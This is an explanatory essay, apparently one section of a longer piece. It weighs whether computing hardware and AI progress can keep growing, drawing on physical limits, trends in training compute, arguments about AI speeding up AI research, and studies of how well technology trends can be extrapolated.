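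Magnetic memory has the best foothold in the market of any unconventional technology. It stores each bit in the alignment of two thin magnetic layers, and carmakers and aerospace firms already use it because it keeps its data without power. In 2026 a group in Israel also used small arrays of it to perform logic. Kurzweil expects a successor to grow from a niche like this one, but so far the niche is for storage. Perkowitz judges that magnetic memory does not yet compete with ordinary RAM. He thinks most of the new approaches may never reach wide use, for economic as well as engineering reasons, and expects gains sooner from adding special units to conventional chips.

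### How far away the ultimate limits are

Optimists can reply that physics leaves an immense amount of room. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with average energy $E$ to change from one distinguishable state to another. That gives a maximum number of operations per second:

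$$\Delta t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

Here $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the computer's mass counts as energy, $E = mc^2$ is about $9\times10^{16}$ joules, and the limit is $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

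*How far can we push computing?*, a magazine analysis from October 2026, puts the gap between this limit and current technology at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending*. The analysis calls the gap in speed the hardest of the four to close. For energy, today's chips are less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum.

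Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach his limits. A computer at the limit would have to convert all its matter into energy, and would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take $4\times10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. If the matter has to remain ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, his estimate falls by ten orders of magnitude, to $10^{40}$ operations per second. There are other practical obstacles, such as getting the data out. Reading $10^{23}$ bits one after another at a trillion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

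### From possible to on schedule

A distant limit means only that one obstacle is far away. To turn it into a date, a forecaster has to assume a rate of progress, which can't be derived from physics. Thirty-five orders of magnitude are about 116 doublings, which would take some 230 years at two years each. If each doubling took 15 percent longer than the one before, the same 116 doublings would take about 150 million years. The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply a slowdown of that size if the industry stopped adding researchers.

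Published estimates of how long progress can continue vary widely. The physicist Lev Levitin, who helped derive a limit on computing speed, thought computers would reach it in about 75 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that extremely optimistic and thought Moore's law would last no more than 20, according to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers*. Markov cites physical bounds that would let Moore's law continue for 150 or 600 years, and an industry roadmap that estimated 10 to 20. He calls the physical bounds too loose to affect practical computers. The roadmap's estimate was shorter because it also took into account manufacturing problems and cost.

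Nearer limits are more informative, but engineers sometimes get around them. A standard optical formula implied that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers printed finer ones by distorting the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. The industry once expected 10-gigahertz processors at its 45-nanometre node but got 3 to 4 gigahertz. Forecasters therefore can't assume either that a known obstacle will hold or that it will be removed on time.

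Whether a successor arrives "in time" also depends on the deadline. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips will reach their efficiency ceiling around 2044. If a new technology again needs 7 to 16 years to go from a first working computer to general use, that first computer would have to exist between about 2028 and 2037. That is possible, although, as the nanotube processor shows, a working computer may not lead to a technology in general use. The deadline is much earlier if the aim is to keep making transistors cheaper, because their cost stopped falling in the 2010s. No candidate for general computing is yet cheaper than silicon, even in a niche. A successor could therefore arrive soon enough to keep energy efficiency rising but decades too late to continue the fall in cost that Moore described.

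## Third point of dispute: does AI progress depend on cheaper hardware?

AI improved enormously in the years after transistors stopped getting cheaper. This counts against the view that progress in general will end when transistors stop getting cheaper, but it doesn't prove that AI can do without better hardware. That depends largely on how much of AI's growth came from cheaper computing, and on whether the other sources of growth can continue without it.

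### Where the growth in training compute came from

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 for the largest language models, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6. A developer can increase it by using more chips, running them for longer or buying chips that perform more operations per dollar.

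Algorithmic progress also contributes, because better methods reach the same result with less computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that it makes a given amount of compute go about 3.5 times further each year. Multiplying this rate by the growth in physical compute gives the growth of "effective compute".

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
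|---|---|---|
| More money's worth of chips in each training run | 2.2-fold | 1.1 |
| Longer training runs | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |
| More performance per dollar of chips | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |
| **Training compute** | **5-fold** | **2.3** |
| Better algorithms | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| **Effective compute** | **17.5-fold** | **4.1** |

The figure for longer runs comes from Epoch AI's analysis of models since 2018, and the first row is what remains after accounting for the other two. The periods differ, so the split is approximate. The first two rows together imply that the cost of a training run grows 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5-fold.

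Cheaper computing therefore accounted for about a seventh of the doublings in effective compute. If performance per dollar stopped improving and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow nearly 12-fold a year. Cheaper transistors contributed even less, since most of the gain in AI chips came from lower precision and better circuit design. This pattern predates the current boom. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

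The weak point is the assumption that budgets would grow and algorithms would improve just as fast without cheaper hardware. Budgets can't grow 3.4-fold a year forever, and researchers need computers to find better algorithms.

### What it would cost to continue

Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. Everything else must then grow by

$$\frac{4.5}{1.35} \approx 3.3$$

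times a year, or about 400-fold in five years. (Epoch AI's current figures, 5 and 1.49, leave almost the same remainder.) A developer that spends $100 million on a training run today would spend about $41 billion on one in five years.

That is roughly what Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now spends on all its computing in a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Neither rate can last long. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year for five more years, it would reach about $41 trillion a year, more than the United States economy produces.

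Longer training runs let a developer reach the same total with fewer chips. If a run lengthens from three months to nine, it needs 137 times as many dollars' worth of chips instead of 412 times. But this too has a limit, because a developer who starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. In a simple model, the resources available at the start of a run grow at a rate $g$, so a run of length $L$ that must finish on a given date achieves a total proportional to

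$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is largest when $L = 1/g$. If those resources grow 3.8-fold a year, the best length is nine months. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, after which compute may grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Without the 1.5-fold contribution from longer runs, 5-fold growth would fall to 3.3-fold.

Power use has to grow even faster than budgets, because energy efficiency improves more slowly than price-performance. In the illustration, compute rises 1,845-fold in five years. If efficiency doubles every 2.8 years, as it recently has in AI chips, the energy for a training run rises 535-fold. A run that draws 20 megawatts today would then draw 10.7 gigawatts, or 3.6 gigawatts if it lasted three times as long. The largest AI data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. On past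 trends, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Human Progress's summary of Epoch AI's data.

A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about 2.1 years to build, and compute in the illustration grows more than 20-fold in that time. A company has to pay for the building long before it knows whether a model of that size is worth training.

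The world's supply of chips also limits AI progress. If chip sales continue on their present trend, the stock of AI computing power will grow about 2.5-fold a year. Once training runs stop getting longer, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would mean that a single run's share of that stock doubles every year. A run that used 2 percent of the world's AI chips would use 64 percent five years later, leaving little for everything else, including serving the customers whose payments fund the next run.

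Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the trends can continue through 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, is less definite. It says progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. These possibilities call for very different preparations, so the finding is mainly useful as a warning against planning for only one.

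### A forecast of what a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a compute slowdown would delay AI. They measured an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do software tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has two equations. The time horizon $Y$ depends on effective training compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$:

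$$Y = F(AC)$$

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, $A$ settles into steady growth too, at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. The time horizon and compute had both grown exponentially, which implies that $F$ is a power law: each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then

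$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of total compute}$$

where $\gamma$ is the exponent of the power law. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Algorithmic progress cannot make up the difference, because it slows along with the compute that feeds it.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same training methods. After accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon. This rose to 95 percent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

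The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. The old trend implies that AI agents will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033, and they would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period.

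Results from 2026 cast doubt on the model's central rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a time horizon of twelve hours. Time horizons therefore doubled every three to four months, twice as fast as before. Under the rule, this would have required total compute to grow about 25-fold that year instead of 5-fold. Two models are a small sample, but Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities also began to rise faster, from 6 points a year to 14, after the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024.

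The slowdown has not arrived, so the forecast of its effects remains untested. A working month is about 167 hours, 3.8 doublings from twelve hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the faster start would bring AI to month-long tasks in the spring of 2028, removing most of the predicted delay for that milestone. At 80 percent reliability, however, Opus 4.6 managed only 70-minute tasks. That leaves seven doublings and puts the milestone around 2030, late enough for a slowdown to make a real difference.

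Because the model assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress, it also rules out AI systems speeding up that progress by doing the work of researchers.

### The software feedback argument

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, argue for that excluded possibility in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The human research workforce grows by only a few percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because companies install more chips and each chip runs better models more efficiently. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the work. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

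They argue that AI research could speed up even if nobody built more hardware. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' second equation can express this if AI researchers take the place of experimental compute. On fixed hardware their number is proportional to $A$, so

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} A^{\lambda} = A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

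This is the general form of Kurzweil's equation. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If each doubling yields less than one, progress on fixed hardware slows down even if every researcher is automated.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

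$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If hardware is fixed, only labour grows, so each doubling of AI researchers counts as 0.55 of a doubling of research effort. Progress would then accelerate only if a full doubling of effort yielded 1.8 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

The growth figures above allow a rough estimate of the actual yield. Algorithms improve by 1.8 doublings a year, while compute grows by 2.3. If the number of researchers has also doubled every year, research effort has grown by 1.6 doublings a year, and each doubling of effort has yielded 1.1 doublings of algorithmic progress. If the number of researchers had not grown, the yield would be 1.7. Both yields are below the threshold, but the second is close enough that a small error in the rate of algorithmic progress could put it above.

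A feedback loop that is too weak to run away on fixed hardware can still speed up progress considerably when hardware grows. If the yield is 1.1, research is fully automated and compute keeps growing at its present rate, algorithms would eventually improve almost four times as fast as they do now. That rate is proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, algorithms would improve half as fast too. In this version of the argument, AI research can restart the acceleration, but hardware must keep growing for the acceleration to continue.

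### AI-assisted chip design

AI can also help design the hardware. In 2021 Google researchers described a system, later called AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, while human designers take weeks or months. Google used it for several generations of its TPU chips. Markov, who calculated the limits on stacked chips, disputes the claim that AlphaChip beats ordinary design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting and testing them, had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. AlphaEvolve also made one important routine 23 percent faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent.

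A 1 percent gain saves a lot of money at this scale, but when training compute grows 5-fold a year, it equals about two days of progress. The loop would have to produce such gains constantly to change the trend.

Manufacturing costs also limit the gains from better chip design. If a maker sells a million GPUs at $30,000 each, even a $270 million design accounts for less than 1 percent of the price. Cheaper design would matter more for chips that sell in small numbers, because it would make specialized chips practical for many more tasks. It could also shorten the time between chip generations, but it would not make wafers cheaper to process or factories quicker to build. AI might eventually improve manufacturing too, but experiments on real wafers take weeks, and better reasoning would not make the machines run faster.

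### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement is unlikely to produce runaway growth. One reason he gives is that ideas get harder to find. His evidence includes a finding by Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold increase in researchers. He also argues that the slowest step in a process limits its speed, so improving the other steps soon stops helping, and that growth uses up resources such as energy and capital. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought only gradual improvement in many tasks, including forecasting the weather and predicting protein shapes.

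Bottlenecks are the strongest argument against a feedback loop that depends on chip factories. The evidence from Moore's law is less conclusive for software. Chip density kept growing exponentially as long as the number of researchers did, and the feedback argument is that AI would make the research workforce grow much faster. The positive $\beta$ in the calculation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. It sets the threshold but doesn't determine whether AI will cross it.

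Magnus Vinding, also a philosopher, questions what the argument assumes about intelligence. In *Two Contrasting Models of "Intelligence" and Future Growth* (2022), he distinguishes the view that clever minds drive growth from the view that growth comes from a whole economy of tools, skills and specialized firms. On the second view, a brilliant AI system is one more tool, and its makers still depend on lithography machines, power stations and thousands of suppliers. Vinding points out that world economic growth peaked around the 1960s and early 1970s, although computers have become vastly more powerful since.

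That is a fair objection to predictions that the whole economy will grow explosively. It applies less to AI research, much of which consists of writing programs and running them. A single company can speed up this work without waiting for new power stations, at least until it needs more chips.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist, gave the simplest example of diminishing returns on the blog of Princeton CITP in January 2018. Chess programs had gained Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period both computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, Felten argued, a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence $I$:

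$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I$$

Intelligence then grows roughly as $t \log t$, only slightly faster than linearly, and there is no explosion. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible in machine design but added that nobody could know for sure.

The example depends on the choice of scale. A player rated 100 points above another is expected to score 64 percent, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. AI progress also looks different on different scales. Epoch AI's index has risen linearly since late 2024, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Self-improvement depends on how much faster research goes when better AI helps with it. Neither scale measures this, so it has to be measured in research itself.

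### What the laboratories report

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

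The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this figure varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the acceleration shows clearly only when the index includes unreleased models, so outsiders cannot fully check that either.

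Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would require researchers to speed up much more than twofold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to roughly 10-fold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and the 10-fold figure assumes that overall progress doubled, when it may have sped up only 1.4-fold.

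Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more computers for experiments, and these computers are separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. Counting them lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If that is right, Anthropic's faster progress depended heavily on buying more hardware, and a company that could not do the same would have gained much less.

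By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

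The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his statement and gives figures from the October report. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

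The two statements are compatible. If writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and waiting for experiments can reduce that further. AI's help may also be offsetting the growing difficulty of research, as extra researchers did for Moore's law. In that case, AI would be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu was speaking after Google had released four models in five weeks, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

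The October report is the better evidence on acceleration because it compares rates of progress over time, while the chief named a cause but did not measure its effect. However, the report covers only one laboratory, and Google's steady rate does not disprove Anthropic's faster one. Google plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year. While the leading laboratories keep adding hardware this quickly, their results cannot show how fast AI would improve without it.

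## Fourth point of dispute: how far can past trends be extrapolated?

All three views depend on extrapolating past trends: price-performance for Kurzweil, the slowdown in transistors for people who expect limits, and spending and algorithmic progress for people who expect growth from other sources. Researchers have tested how well such extrapolations work by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to some past year and comparing it with what happened afterward.

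### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One, a generalized version of Moore's law, holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another, Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four used annual production, combined two of these ideas or added a time lag.

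Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped a formula by Nordhaus, which combines the two, from the comparison because its forecasts were so erratic, even though it fitted past data well. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast well.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost depends on cumulative production $x$ with exponent $w$, and production grows at a rate $g$, then

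$$\text{cost} \propto x^{-w}, \quad x \propto e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{cost} \propto e^{-wgt}$$

This is equivalent to Moore's law, with cost falling at the rate $wg$. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. The two laws' predictions differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. AI chips could become a test because their sales have surged, which under Wright's law should make their costs fall faster. Their price-performance has not begun to improve faster so far, but the record is too short to decide between the two laws.

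The forecasts were less accurate for years further ahead. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected such forecasts to be off by a factor that was typically 2 for 2020 and about 5 for 2030. Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing the best formula.

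### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such a forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$\log c_t = \log c_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage raises the cost one year, nothing pulls it back to the old trend line, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. Let $K$ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, $m$ the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and $\tau$ the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

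$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds $K^2$. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and an error in that average repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon.

For a technology with yearly shocks of 0.2 and 20 years of past data, a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of

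$$\sqrt{0.2^2\left(10 + \frac{10^2}{20}\right)} = \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$$

Since $e^{0.77}$ is about 2.2, the actual cost should fall within a factor of 2.2 of the forecast about two times in three, and within 4.6 nineteen times in twenty. Even unlimited past data would reduce the factor of 2.2 only to 1.9, because most of the error comes from future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. Correcting for this widens the range in the example from 2.2 to 2.8. The table applies the corrected formula to five of their technologies, using all the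 past data for each.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Forecast fall over ten years | Typical error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| DRAM | 36% | 90-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 150-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Hard drives | 44% | 330-fold | 5.3-fold |

Technologies that improve faster are generally harder to forecast, and computing hardware improves very fast. But the uncertainty is small relative to the expected gain. For transistors, a 3.2-fold error in either direction corresponds to a doubling time between 1.1 and 1.8 years. A forecaster who accepts this model can be confident of large improvements over a decade without knowing their precise size.

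However, the test is biased in favour of extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. Even among the 53 that improved, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that the drift never changes. Some trends in the data did change, and the record that Farmer and Lafond matched includes the resulting errors. Their margins therefore allow for an ordinary amount of disruption, but not for a lasting change in one particular technology.

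Transistors show how much this matters. The forecast in the table is a 150-fold fall in cost over ten years. Intel's figures for 2002 to 2014 imply only about a 6-fold fall per decade, an outcome to which the model gives about one chance in 200. If the cost had not fallen at all, as chip buyers reported for the years after about 2012, the error would have exceeded four standard deviations, which the model gives less than one chance in 10,000. (The older figures are prices and Intel's are manufacturing costs, but that difference is far too small to account for the gap.)

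An engineer in 2005 had reasons to expect such a change, though they didn't appear in any price series. Voltages had stopped falling, and manufacturers were making their last move to larger wafers. But experts have their own biases. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, and they recommend using statistical and expert forecasts together.

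### Exponential or logistic?

People who expect limits often propose a logistic curve in place of the exponential, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because its height has almost no effect on them. If $p$ is the share of the ceiling reached, the exponential that matches the early growth exceeds the logistic by a fraction $p/(1-p)$. This is 11 percent at a tenth of the ceiling, 33 percent at a quarter and 100 percent at half.

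These gaps are small compared with ordinary forecast errors. When the logistic reaches half its ceiling, it is half the exponential, a gap of 0.69 in natural logarithms, while the standard deviation in the ten-year example was 0.77. A forecaster who had extended the exponential ten years earlier would see an error of normal size and have no strong reason to suspect a ceiling.

With perfect data, three points would be enough to find the ceiling of a true logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect data fail if the curve has a slightly different shape. They replace the logistic factor $1 - y/L$, where $y$ is the quantity and $L$ its ceiling, with

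$$\min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2y}{L}\right)$$

Growth is then exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. If the quantity is now 1, its ceiling could be 3 or 3,000, and nobody could tell which from the measurements made so far. Real processes can behave like this when early and later growth come from different groups. For example, the number of people who buy a new product first is little help in predicting how many cautious buyers will follow.

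Forecasters who fit logistic curves anyway tend to predict the slowdown too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues give two examples. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A paper published in July 2020 predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but there were at least ten times as many.

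So a forecaster should not treat a good exponential fit as evidence that no ceiling exists, or a good logistic fit as evidence of where the ceiling is. Forecasters can locate the ceiling from the data only once growth has passed its midpoint, when the forecast is much less useful.

### Modis's logistic case against Kurzweil

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues against Kurzweil's predictions on the grounds that all exponential growth in nature is the early part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil accepts that limits exist but thinks they are too distant to matter this century, so he and Modis disagree about how high the limits are.

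Modis tries to estimate how much growth a trend has left from what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the point where a curve starts to look explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, because rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent bend, but he gives the word his own meaning. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that growth cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 percent of its ceiling. By 13 percent, the logistic has fallen 15 percent below the exponential, and people would notice the gap. A trend that already matters and still looks exponential therefore has only a seven- to tenfold increase left.

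Neither number applies well to computing. The 10 percent comes mainly from an analogy with tree seedlings, which animals can easily trample while they are small. Computers already mattered a great deal in 1985, yet by Nordhaus's estimates their price-performance rose about a millionfold over the next 21 years. A gap of 15 percent is easy to miss in transistor prices, which typically vary by about 24 percent a year around their trend.

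*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) also fits a logistic curve to the number of transistors per microprocessor. The curve reaches a ceiling of slightly under 10 billion in the late 2020s, but Modis had required it to level off by then, so the date was an assumption. The H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Modis's curve was for ordinary processors, but the result still looks very much like the usual bias towards low ceilings.

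Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's evidence is stronger. Kurzweil reports a high correlation for each of his exponential fits, but the correlation can be high even when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. For American economic output, Modis found that a logistic curve had about a third of the exponential's error on a standard measure of fit. Kurzweil also cites 15 lists of milestones in the history of the universe as evidence that change in general is accelerating, and he treats the lists as independent. But Modis had compiled 14 of them himself. One of those consisted of his own guesses, and he supplied the dates for another, which had come without any. The fifteenth list was an average of 13 others.

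Modis calculates that if those milestones followed an exponential pattern, 2025 alone would have brought more of them than the whole twentieth century. That year did not bring that many events on the scale of the Internet. This is evidence against a general law of acceleration, but weaker evidence against a law about computing.

Kurzweil argues that as one logistic curve ends, another begins. Modis replies that periods of slow growth separate the curves, and that a larger logistic curve limits the whole series. Computing had such a period after 1975, followed by the fastest decade in Nordhaus's series. This supports Modis's claim about slow growth between curves but provides no evidence of a larger limit.

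### A forecast that starts from a physical limit

If past data don't show where growth will stop, a forecaster can use a limit from physics. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 forecast by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, does this with data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in performance.

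Their model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size that the model draws at random, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The number of cores keeps growing until each core has about the minimum number of transistors it needs to work. Across a thousand simulations, the median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033. Performance stops growing between 2027 and 2035, at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

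The result depends heavily on how transistor size is defined. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the name of the process node because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. But node names, including the 0.7 nm of IBM's nanostack, no longer measure a length, so they could reach the model's limit while real transistors still had room to shrink. Manufacturers could also stop shrinking transistors before then because of cost.

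The forecast also leaves out stacked transistors and the matrix-arithmetic circuits that most AI calculations use. The H100 already performs $4\times10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second, so AI performance could keep rising even if 32-bit performance stopped growing as forecast.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to project, as they explain in a discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance*. Their estimate of $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ operations per dollar seems to omit the price of the chip. That is roughly how many operations one chip would perform in three years, so at $10,000 a chip the figure would be 10,000 times lower. A physical limit provides a ceiling that the data cannot, but estimating when progress will reach it still requires extending the old trend, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu say that progress could slow before then.

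### The record of the pessimists

People have often announced the end of Moore's law. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* includes a joke that the number of people doing so doubles every two years. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, the chip analyst Dan Hutcheson puts his record against such predictions at 38 to 0. Speakers at an industry panel described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* readily recalled similar predictions that had failed.

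The thirty-eight failed announcements of the end of Moore's law are weaker evidence than they seem, because a trend can end only once and every announcement before then is wrong, however soon the end comes. They show that the people who made them underestimated engineers, but not that the thirty-ninth will fail. Hutcheson himself now argues that inflation and extra processing steps can break the law.

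The accuracy of Moore's own forecast also depends on how Moore's law is defined. Modis recounts that in 1995 Moore expected five more chip generations, and later put the end at around 2015. Transistor counts kept rising after 2015, so by that measure Moore's date was too early. If the law is about cost, as it was in Moore's first article, the forecast was quite good.

### The record of the optimists

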